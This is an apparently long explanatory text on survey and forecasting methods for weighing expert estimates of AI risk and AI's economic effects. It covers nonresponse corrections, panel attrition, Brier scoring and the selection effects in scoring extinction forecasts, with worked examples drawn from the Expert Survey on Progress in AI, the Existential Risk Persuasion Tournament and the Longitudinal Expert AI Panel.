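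Before the first estimate, members should write down what they stand to gain or lose, including salaries, shares, research grants, and book sales or donations that depend on public alarm. Organisers can publish these interests beside the estimates. Ten people are too few to show that money influenced the answers, but if only the members with shares put the risk at zero, readers will know whose reasons to examine first.

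Before the second estimate, the facilitator can run an exercise that the psychologist Gary Klein calls a premortem. Members imagine that ten years have passed and their conclusion has proved badly wrong, and each writes down why before anyone speaks. A group that expects workers to adapt might suggest that people retrained for jobs that AI then took over, while one that expects disaster would need to explain how the decade passed without one. Members can voice doubts without seeming disloyal because finding faults is the task. But people can invent a plausible story for almost any failure, so a long list of reasons does not by itself justify changing an estimate.

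Organisers should publish each member's estimate and reasons alongside the average. If nine members put a risk at 20% and one puts it at 80%, the average is 26%, a figure that no member gave. The dissenter may be mistaken, or may be the only member who has seen the unpublished tests.

### Asking people about those who are absent

When researchers can't reach the missing people, they can ask others about them. The network scale-up method uses their answers to estimate how many people are missing. The anthropologist H. Russell Bernard and his colleagues developed it after the 1985 Mexico City earthquake to estimate the number of deaths by asking people how many victims they had known.

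The method assumes that the missing make up the same share of respondents' acquaintances as of the whole population:

number missing = population × (missing people whom respondents know / all people whom respondents know)

Suppose 20,000 people worked in AI at some point in the last five years, and a researcher wants to know how many have left. She asks 300 of those still in the field how many of the 20,000 they know, and how many of those acquaintances have left. Their answers add up to 18,000 acquaintances, of whom 540 have left. That is 3%, which implies that about 600 of the 20,000 have left.

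This estimate will be too low if people lose touch with colleagues who leave. If respondents are only half as likely to know a leaver as to know someone still in the field, the true number is nearly 1,200. The estimate can also be too high if respondents count a famous leaver they have never met. If all 300 count the same well-known critic, it rises from 600 to more than 900. Researchers therefore count only acquaintances who would also recognise the respondent and, usually, have been in contact with them in the last two years. They also ask about groups whose size they already know, such as people who work for a particular company, to check the accuracy of the answers.

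The method fails when respondents don't know the relevant fact. If the researcher wanted to count only people who left because of safety concerns, and half of them had told colleagues they were leaving for family reasons, her estimate would be half the true number. The method also misses people who had no surviving acquaintances. After an earthquake, nobody may be left to report a household that died together and knew few people outside it, so reports about the dead can also have survivorship bias.

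Reports about others are most reliable for facts that an acquaintance could observe, such as whether someone has a job or has moved away. They are much less reliable for opinions, partly because people tend to assume others agree with them. An optimistic researcher may say that her former colleagues left for better pay, while a worried one may say that they left in despair. Such reports are best used to find the former colleagues and ask them directly.

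## Adjusting survey results for the people who are missing

Even after reminders, payments and personal appeals, most experts who receive a survey don't answer it. Researchers can adjust the results, but every adjustment relies on an assumption about what the missing answers would have been. Some methods need strong assumptions to give a single figure, while others assume almost nothing and give a wide range.

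### Weighting by known traits

Weighting means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the target population on known traits. Suppose half of all AI researchers are academics and half work in industry, but academics make up 80% of survey respondents. The academics who respond put some risk at 10% on average, and the industry respondents put it at 4%, so the raw average is 8.8%. To match the population, an analyst counts each academic's answer 0.625 times (50 divided by 80) and each industry respondent's answer 2.5 times (50 divided by 20), which gives a weighted average of 7%.

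The 7% is right only if, within each group, answering the survey is unrelated to opinion. Academics who answered must think the same, on average, as academics who didn't, and the same must be true of industry staff. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". The survey's answers alone can't confirm it.

If the assumption is wrong, weighting can make the result worse. Suppose the academics who responded are typical of academics, but worried industry staff keep quiet because they fear their employers, and industry staff as a whole would put the risk at 12%. The true average is then 11%. The weighted figure of 7% is further from it than the raw figure of 8.8%, because weighting gives more influence to the industry respondents, who are less worried than their colleagues.

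Weighting by a trait also does little if people with and without it hold similar opinions. For example, weighting the Expert Survey on Progress in AI by employer would barely have changed its median risk estimate, because the median was the same for academics and industry staff.

Weighting also makes a result less precise, because it gives a few people's answers much more influence. In the example, the weighted average of 100 respondents is about as precise as an unweighted average of 64, if opinions vary equally in both groups.

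### Heckman's selection model

Weighting can't correct for reasons that nobody recorded, such as a dislike of the questions. In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a model that tries to do so. He was studying wages, which researchers can see only for people who have jobs. For a survey, the model has one equation for whether a person answers and another for the person's opinion:

answers if zγ + u > 0

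opinion = xβ + e, known only for people who answer

Here x stands for traits such as age and employer, and z for the same traits plus anything else that affects whether people answer. The model estimates β and γ, which measure how much each trait matters. The terms u and e cover everything the researcher didn't measure, and the model assumes that they follow a joint bell curve. If people who are unusually keen to answer are also unusually worried, u and e have a positive correlation, ρ. The average opinion among people who answer is then:

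xβ + ρσ × φ(zγ) / Φ(zγ)

The second part is the correction term, where Φ(zγ) is the chance that a person with those traits answers, φ(zγ) is the height of the standard bell curve at zγ, and σ is the spread of e. The term is large when few people answer and shrinks towards zero as the response rate approaches 100%. A researcher first estimates each person's chance of answering, uses it to calculate φ/Φ, and then estimates how opinion varies with both x and φ/Φ. Removing the correction term from the fitted equation gives an estimate for the whole population.

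The model works reliably only if it includes a variable that affects whether people answer but not what they think. Without one, the correction term depends on the same traits that predict opinion, and only its slight curve separates it from their direct effects. The result then relies heavily on the assumption of a bell curve.

A payment offered at random can serve this purpose. Because chance decides who gets the offer, the people who get it and those who don't hold the same opinions on average. If the two groups' answers differ, the payment must have attracted different kinds of people, provided that it didn't change what anyone said.

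Suppose 15% of people answer without payment and put a risk at 13% on average, while 30% answer when paid and put it at 12%. The people who answered only for the money must have averaged 11%. The ratio φ/Φ is 1.55 for the unpaid group and 1.16 for the paid one, so the average answer falls by one point as the ratio falls by 0.39. If everyone answered, the ratio would be 0, and extending the pattern that far gives a population average of about 9%.

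This figure is sensitive to the model's assumptions and to small changes in the data. If opinion instead changed in a straight line from the person most willing to answer to the least willing, the same data would give about 7%. If the paid group had averaged 12.5% instead of 12%, Heckman's model would give 11%. The Expert Survey's trial of $50 payments had about 1,000 people in each group. If the offers were random, comparing the two groups' answers would be a useful check, but probably too imprecise to detect a one-point difference.

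### How the corrections did against official records

Researchers could check such corrections against official records in a Norwegian survey. In April 2020, Statistics Norway invited a random sample of adults to answer questions about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. It randomly assigned them either no prize or a 1% to 10% chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. The response rate rose from 46% with no prize to 52% with the best odds. Statistics Norway could link everyone it had invited to official records, so Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues knew the employment and earnings of the people who didn't answer (*Selection in Surveys*, 2021).

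| Source or method | Share employed before the lockdown |
|---|---|
| Official records | 57% |
| Respondents offered no prize | 63% |
| Respondents offered the best odds | 68% |
| Straight-line correction | 77% |
| Heckman's model | 83% |
| Range allowing for any answers from the missing people | 30% to 83% |

The prize attracted more respondents, but as a group they were less typical, and both corrections then moved the estimate further from the truth. Weighting by age, sex, schooling and immigration status also left substantial errors and made some larger. Among people offered the best odds, it raised the overstatement of job losses from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points.

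Dutz and colleagues think the corrections failed because some nonrespondents saw the invitation and decided it wasn't worth their time, while others never saw it. People who answered because of the prize were unusually likely to have had jobs, so the models predicted even higher employment among those who still hadn't answered. But people who answered only after a late reminder were less likely to have had jobs, and those who never saw an invitation may have resembled them.

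The researchers built a model that uses both the prizes and the timing of reminders, and its estimates came closer to the truth. The model assumes that a person's answer stays the same from one reminder to the next. They point out that this assumption suits facts about the past better than beliefs about the future, so the model is less suitable for forecasts about AI.

Many surveys don't offer randomly assigned payments. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) proposes extrapolating from early and late respondents to people who never answer. This works only if the trend from early to late respondents continues among those people. A researcher who refuses on principle, as Hubert Dreyfus did, may have little in common with one who answers the third reminder. Payments have the same weakness, since they provide no information about people who would refuse any amount.

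### Bounds that allow for any answer

Bounds are the lowest and highest values a result could take whatever the missing people would have said. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, showed how to calculate them without assuming anything about why people are missing. For a yes-or-no question:

true share = r × p + (1 − r) × q

Here r is the response rate, p is the share of respondents who said yes, and q is the unknown share among everyone else. Setting q to 0 gives the lower bound and setting it to 1 gives the upper bound.

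The 2023 Expert Survey had a response rate of 15%. On the version of the question that produced the highest figure, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The true share could be anywhere from 7.7% (0.15 × 51%), if none of the non-respondents agreed, to 92.7% (7.7% + 85%), if all of them did.

The gap between the bounds always equals the share of people who are missing, however many people the researchers invite. The calculation takes respondents' answers at face value and leaves out random sampling error, so the full uncertainty is slightly larger.

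Bounds are more useful when fewer people are missing. Manski's example is a study of how many homeless people in Minneapolis had a home six months after a first interview. The researchers found 64 of the 106 men again, and 21 of those had a home. The share for all 106 was therefore between 20% (if none of the 42 missing men had a home) and 59% (if all of them did). For women the range was 10% to 65%. Among the people they found, men were more likely than women to have a home (33% against 21%), but the two ranges overlap, so the opposite could be true of the full groups.

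The same method works for an average if the answers have a known minimum and maximum, as probabilities do. The bounds on a median are almost useless once more than half of the people are missing, because their answers could all be very high or all very low.

### Limiting how far non-respondents can differ

Few people would believe that every non-respondent disagrees with the respondents, so a range of 7.7% to 92.7% is wider than it needs to be. Assuming that non-respondents are just like respondents makes the range too narrow. Kline and Santos (2013), in *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions*, propose reporting results for a series of limits on how much the two groups differ, ranging between these extremes. Readers can then pick the limit they find believable.

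The limit, k, is the largest gap allowed between respondents and non-respondents. Among respondents, 51% put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, so if k is 10 percentage points, the share among non-respondents must lie between 41% and 61%. Because non-respondents make up 85% of the people invited, the overall share can differ from 51% by at most 8.5 points.

| Largest gap allowed | Possible share of everyone invited |
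|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| 5 points | 47% to 55% |
| 10 points | 42.5% to 59.5% |
| 20 points | 34% to 68% |
| 30 points | 25.5% to 76.5% |
| No limit | 7.7% to 92.7% |

Kline and Santos also look for the smallest gap between respondents and non-respondents that would overturn a conclusion. The claim that most AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe fails if non-respondents are just 1.2 percentage points less likely to say so. The claim that at least a quarter do holds for any gap up to about 30 points.

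Another way to set the limit is to assume that some of the non-respondents resemble the respondents and the rest could think anything. The true share would lie between 40% and 61% if a quarter of the non-respondents could think anything, and between 29% and 72% if half could.

Outside records can help people choose a sensible limit. Kline and Santos used tax records from 1973 to find the earnings of Americans who hadn't given valid figures in a government survey. People with very high or very low earnings were the most likely to be missing. In the Norwegian survey, the gap in employment between respondents and non-respondents was about 11 points with no prize and 22 points with the best odds of winning one. The gap may be different for opinions about AI, but 20 points would not be extraordinary.

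In the Expert Survey, a gap of 20 points in the reassuring direction would mean that concerned researchers were about twice as likely to answer as the others. About a third of everyone invited, rather than most of them, would then see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

### Economists' forecasts of AI's effects

Missing respondents also matter for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), one of the most detailed sources of reassurance about AI and the economy. In its survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, experts and members of the public forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050.

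| Group | How the researchers found them | Final sample |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | Authors of research on AI, growth or technology, speakers at events on AI and the economy, staff of leading economics institutions, and well-known economists such as Nobel laureates | 69 |
| AI experts | Staff of leading AI companies and well-funded start-ups, and AI policy researchers at US think tanks | 52 |
| Superforecasters | Contacts from earlier projects | 38 |
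| General public | An online survey panel | 401 |

The researchers contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 of them (3%) completed the survey. Removing people who didn't meet the criteria left 121. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid experts $100 an hour for between five and ten hours. The completion rate was 70% among the superforecasters contacted and 29% among the public.

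Participants forecast what they actually expected, and also what would happen if AI progress by 2030 turned out to be slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The economists gave this a 14% chance on average. The median forecasts for 2050 were:

| Group | Annual growth | Annual growth with rapid progress | Labour force participation | Participation with rapid progress |
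|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. For 2030, the economists expected 2.5% growth and 61% participation, or 3.3% growth and about 59% participation if progress is rapid.

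The economists expected growth to stay close to its recent rate of 2.4%, and they expected even rapid AI progress to bring growth rates that the US has seen before. This supports the reassurance that AI won't upend the economy, but the employment forecasts are less comforting. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts for rapid and slow progress, and estimate that rapid progress would take about 10 million people out of the labour force by 2050.

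The economists were also very unsure about the rapid scenario. Their typical 80% ranges for 2050 were 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for participation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study with academic and Federal Reserve researchers.

The economists disagreed more about how AI would affect the economy than about how fast it would improve. In their forecasts of growth in 2030, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI progress accounted for 16% of the total variation, while disagreement about the pace of progress accounted for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. The split is approximate, because two people could picture different levels of AI in the same scenario.

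The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies take decades to spread and raise productivity. They cited electrification, cars and personal computers, so their forecasts depend partly on a reference class of technologies that succeeded, even though the researchers chose the forecasters by explicit rules. The survey also displayed past data prominently, which Karger and colleagues say may have kept forecasts too close to historical rates.

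### What reweighting the economists changed

The economists who took part were younger and less experienced than those invited, and a larger share of them lived in Europe. People with more than 20 years' experience made up 57% of the economists invited but 26% of the sample (about 18 people). North Americans made up 55% of those invited and 35% of the sample.

Karger and colleagues used raking to correct for experience and continent. This method adjusts the weights until the sample matches the target population on experience, then adjusts them again to match it on continent. The second adjustment partly undoes the first, so the computer repeats both until the sample matches on both traits. The economist with the largest weight counted about 13 times as much as the one with the smallest.

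| Economists' median forecast | Before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2050 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth in 2050 with rapid progress | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Participation in 2050 | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Participation in 2050 with rapid progress | 58.0% | 55.0% |

Weighting left the main growth forecast unchanged but made the other three gloomier, so the study would have been more reassuring without it. The largest change was three percentage points, or about 8 million people at the current size of the adult population.

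Karger and colleagues say these changes don't significantly affect their conclusions, because they are small compared with the economists' uncertainty about the future. That is a fair point about predicting 2050, but weighting is meant to estimate what the typical economist thinks. A three-point change in that estimate is large when the forecast is for a fall of about seven points from today's rate.

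The weights match the sample to the invited economists on experience and continent only. Economists with at least 10,000 citations made up 26% of those invited and 10% of the sample, but the researchers didn't weight by citations because a sample of 69 is too small to match on many traits at once. If highly cited economists have different views from others with the same experience, the weighted results are still biased.

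The researchers did not weight the other groups, and they warn that those results describe only the people who took part. Some of the public's answers are also missing because the researchers dropped forecasts that contradicted each other, such as an overall growth forecast higher than the same person's forecasts for all three scenarios. They asked experts to review their own contradictory answers first, but did not ask members of the public to do so. The public's growth figures therefore come from 261 of the 401 people, and dropping the others lowered the median forecast for 2050 under rapid progress from 5.0% to 4.5%.

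With a response rate near 3%, the median for everyone invited depends almost entirely on the people who didn't answer. Bounds that allow them any answer would therefore be too wide to be useful, but assuming a limit on how far non-respondents differ from respondents still helps with some of the study's findings. For example, 72% of the economists who responded supported a retraining programme for workers displaced by automation. Most of those invited would also support it unless support among non-respondents was more than about 22 points lower. Only 14% of respondents supported a government job guarantee, and support would have to be about 37 points higher among non-respondents for most of those invited to favour it.

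### Groups with no respondents

No method can recover the opinions of a group in which nobody answered. There are no answers to weight, and Heckman's model can estimate the group's opinions only on the assumption that they follow the same pattern as everyone else's. Analysts often merge a very small or empty group with a similar one, which assumes that the two groups think alike.

Researchers can still bound the effect of a missing group if they know its size. Economists with more than ten papers in the field's five leading journals made up 4% of the people Karger and colleagues invited, and none took part. Including their views could change the share who support a policy by at most four percentage points.

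People who were never on the list are a bigger problem. The survey counted people as AI industry professionals only if they worked in the industry in 2025 or 2026, so it could not include someone who had left in 2024. Weighting the answers of the remaining staff would reveal nothing about those who left, and researchers can't calculate bounds either if nobody knows how many people left.

The only real remedy is to get answers from some of the missing people, and even a few can help a lot if they are chosen at random. Suppose a survey misses former staff, who are 20% of the target population, and half of the other 80% agree with some statement. The overall share who agree could then be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If a researcher picks ten former staff at random and all ten answer and agree, then very likely at least 74% of former staff agree, which would put the overall share between about 55%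 and 60%.

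## Running and scoring a forecasting panel

A forecasting panel repeatedly asks the same people questions and checks their answers against what happens. If the panel has a good record, listeners don't have to rely on its members' reputations. But selection can distort that record. Organisers often choose members because their earlier forecasts came true, and members who lose interest or change careers stop answering. Forecasts on some questions, such as whether AI will kill everyone, can be scored only if the answer is no, because otherwise nobody would be left to score them.

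### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens (0.3²) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7²). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports r, her expected score is:

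p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on her report, so she does best by setting r equal to p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

Awarding prizes only to the best forecasters can encourage exaggerated forecasts. Someone who exaggerates will probably finish near the top or near the bottom, which is an attractive gamble when only the top is paid. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that large prizes for top performers can have this effect.

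### Luck and skill

Suppose 1,024 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. On average, one of them gets all ten right, ten get nine right and 45 get eight right. The top 2%, about 20 people, average 8.6 correct answers by chance, and they should average about five on the next ten questions.

A second test separates skill from luck. Suppose instead that 24 of the 1,024 people have real skill and get 80% of questions right, while the rest still toss coins. Typically, two or three skilled people and one coin-tosser will get a perfect score in the first round. If all the perfect scorers answer ten more questions, they will average about seven correct, which is more than the five expected from luck alone but well short of ten. The second test works only if everyone who did well on the first takes it, including those who would rather not risk their record.

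Superforecasters have passed such a test. Most finished in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and others, which found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years. That is strong evidence of skill at geopolitical questions, but it doesn't show that they are equally good at forecasting AI.

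A reputation based on one spectacular prediction is much weaker evidence. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang analysed several years of experts' quarterly interest rate and inflation forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the experts whose predictions were closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. Those who had been right once or twice about something unusual gained a reputation for insight, but were wrong more often than not. The researchers' explanation, reported in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions.

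The Brier score, on which lower is better, penalizes forecasters who constantly predict a rare event. Suppose a market crashes in one year out of ten. A forecaster who gives a crash a 90% chance every year averages 0.73, while one who gives it a 10% chance averages 0.09. Yet after a crash, only the first can claim to have seen it coming. A listener should therefore ask for all of a forecaster's dated predictions before trusting someone who correctly predicted a breakthrough or a disappointment in AI.

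### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October they answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, with rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI. Discussion during the tournament barely changed either group's views.

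By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the progress in AI that then occurred:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
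| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

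The participants overestimated progress in green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. For the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own field.

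Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that nothing would change. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. The rule does well on such questions, but it would fail in the cases that worry people about AI. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate, but it still didn't beat a simple extrapolation of current trends.

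Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so neither optimists nor pessimists can cite the tournament as proof that better forecasters agree with them. The result doesn't rule out a link, because only a few of the questions were about AI and most participants were good forecasters. A link is harder to detect when people differ little in skill. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

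### Who joined and who left the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute has asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel for forecasts about once a month since June 2025. Murphy and colleagues recruited from four groups: computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, and policy researchers. They used lists of highly cited authors, conference papers, company staff and think tank researchers, as well as *Time* magazine's lists of influential people in AI. They also asked each invitee to recommend two people likely to agree with them and two likely to disagree.

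The lists held about 4,000 names, and 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. They earn about $167 a survey, plus prizes for accuracy and good explanations. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also took part.

People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of the experts invited and 28% of those who took part. The definition of ties was broad enough to include anyone whose work focused on AI safety. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of participants. Weighting for these and other traits barely changed the results. However, several members skip questions on which they have inside information, so the panel loses some of its best-informed forecasts, and weighting could not replace them.

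The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by another 4% before the third. Attrition biases a panel if those who leave hold different views from those who stay. Suppose half of 100 members expect rapid progress. If 20% of them and 40% of the others leave, 57% of the remaining members will expect rapid progress, even though nobody has changed their mind.

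One way to avoid this error is to compare the same people over time. In its first wave, and again in its eighth in April and May 2026, the panel rated how much AI would affect society by 2040. Level 7 on the scale is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both waves. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

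These increases are real changes of opinion among the people who stayed, but those who left might have changed their minds differently. The 264 equal about two thirds of the number of experts and superforecasters who took part in the first three waves. If a third of the experts left, the average among them would have had to fall by 0.40 to cancel out the increase among those who stayed. That is possible, but the fall would be twice as large as the increase.

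Little is known about the members who left. Murphy and colleagues break down the small drop before the third wave by profession (1.7% among economists and 7.2% among policy researchers), but not the much larger drop before the second. The institute's account of the eighth wave doesn't compare the first forecasts of members who left with those of members who stayed. The organisers could easily make this comparison, because they already have the forecasts.

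Organisers should also record why people leave. Panel members may move, avoid contact, refuse to continue or die, according to NIMLAS's *Attrition Research Review* (2026), and researchers can't always tell a death from a lost address. In an AI panel, leaving for a job that forbids public forecasts is very different from leaving because the questions seem pointless.

### Questions that the panel will settle itself

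Some of the panel's questions can't be settled by outside evidence, so the organisers plan to settle them by asking the panel again. In the first wave, members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the first version of the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

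Two critics, Yarrow Bouchard and the pseudonymous blogger titotal, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. An example adapted from titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows the difference. Suppose a panel member thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. She should expect an average share of 36% (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). That is her best answer if the organisers score squared errors, as they do here. If they scored absolute errors, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results.

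Few people would work this out in the middle of a survey. One superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question. Others may have given their own probability of rapid progress, and nobody can now tell which question each person answered.

The organisers corrected the report's wording but defended the question. They wanted a forecast they could score, and people may disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. They also said that asking how the panel will vote separates a stubborn member's own opinion from what that member expects other experts to think, and that the report's main findings rest on many other questions. These are reasonable points, but it would be better to do as titotal proposes and ask members directly for their probability of rapid progress, with separate questions about how the panel will vote.

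Bouchard also argued that the "slow" description already assumes a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. Someone who expects less than that has to choose "slow" anyway.

Attrition makes such questions even harder to interpret. If members who think AI is overhyped get bored and leave, the panel of 2030 will report faster progress than the original panel would have. For another question of this type, about the limitations of AI, the organisers plan to weight the answers or recruit a similar panel if the panel's make-up changes significantly. That would restore the mix of professions, but not necessarily the mix of opinions.

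The panel's forecast of AGI depends on what the panel itself will think, possibly decades from now. In the eighth wave, members estimated the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. Few of today's members are likely to be on the panel by the end of the century.

### Scoring forecasts of AI progress

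Scoring long-range forecasts early can introduce a new selection effect. A prediction that something will happen by 2040 can come true at any time, but it can't fail until 2040. The first forecasts settled will therefore all be successes, which favours people who gave high probabilities.

Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten breakthroughs a 30% chance of happening by 2040, another gives each a 90% chance, and three happen by then. When the first breakthrough arrives, the cautious forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.49 on it and the bold one gets 0.01, where lower is better. Once all ten questions are scored in 2040, the cautious forecaster averages 0.21 and the bold one 0.57. Comparing the forecasters fairly requires waiting for the deadline or using questions with earlier deadlines.

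In the panel's best-known mathematics forecast, made in 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, six of which were unsolved at the time. In November 2026 AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

For a solution to count under the panel's rules, the Clay Institute must report it. If people testify that AI assisted them, most of a group of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. If the solution meets these rules, a 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, which gets 0.04 or better, and another quarter gave 30% or less, which gets 0.49 or worse. The panel's forecasts for the end of 2027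 and the end of 2030 will better test whether members expected the proof so soon.

The panel seems to have underestimated AI on FrontierMath too, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 75% of the first three tiers by the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the fourth and hardest tier in September 2026. The panel's forecast didn't cover that tier, but a system that solves nearly all of the hardest problems should do at least as well on easier ones.

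Forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete also look too low. METR measures the length of software tasks by how long they take skilled people. In the eighth wave, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for one model.

In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that these task lengths were doubling about every 3.6 months. By then, public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. That figure can't settle the panel's forecast, because it uses a lower success rate and a new set of tasks. But if the task length at 80% success has also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it passed eight hours in about October and will reach 14 hours by the end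 of the year. The median forecast for passing eight hours was 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts.

Not all of the panel's forecasts were too cautious. The experts' combined forecast was that self-driving cars would provide about 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, and the median expert expected 20% in 2030. In November 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. That is about 0.5% of all trips, using the panel organisers' estimate of 13.6 million a day in 2024. Other companies' rides would add to this, but the total would have to grow very fast to reach 7% in 2027.

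Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped to analyse a survey of 421 people who had forecast what would happen in 2025. Most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media, and three quarters gave advanced AI more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If alarm made people exaggerate short-term progress, their forecasts should have been too high:

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
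|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test | 62% | 82% |
| Score on OSWorld, a test of using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

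The forecasters overestimated the programming score and public concern but underestimated two other test scores and revenue, so their worries about AI didn't make their forecasts consistently too high. Good one-year forecasts also don't show that they are right about catastrophe. Forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI also asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median forecast gave an even chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about three years after the survey. Half of all events should happen before their median forecast date, so an early arrival doesn't by itself make a forecast wrong. But if the chance was the same every year, a median of 27 years implies only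 about a 7% chance of success within three.

The same respondents expected it to take 22 years for AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. This forecast is harder to score because the question also required AI to do so routinely and to come up with the theorems itself.

These results count against reassurances that depend on AI's abilities improving slowly. They are weaker evidence about reassurances that depend on slow adoption, because the panel was too optimistic about self-driving cars while the newsletter readers were too cautious about revenue.

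### Why nobody can score extinction forecasts normally

An extinction forecast can be scored only if people survive, so the scoring has an observation selection effect. Any forecast that gets scored, with stated probability r, has a Brier score of r². A forecaster who wants the lowest score, which is the best one, should therefore report zero, even if she believes the risk is 20%.

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2050 at 0%, 5% and 20%. If people are still alive in 2050, their Brier scores will be 0, 0.0025 and 0.04, where lower is better, so the most reassuring forecaster will rank first. If everyone had died, the ranking would be reversed, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Organisers who used these scores to choose their next panel would select people who had reported low risks, whether or not those forecasts were reasonable.

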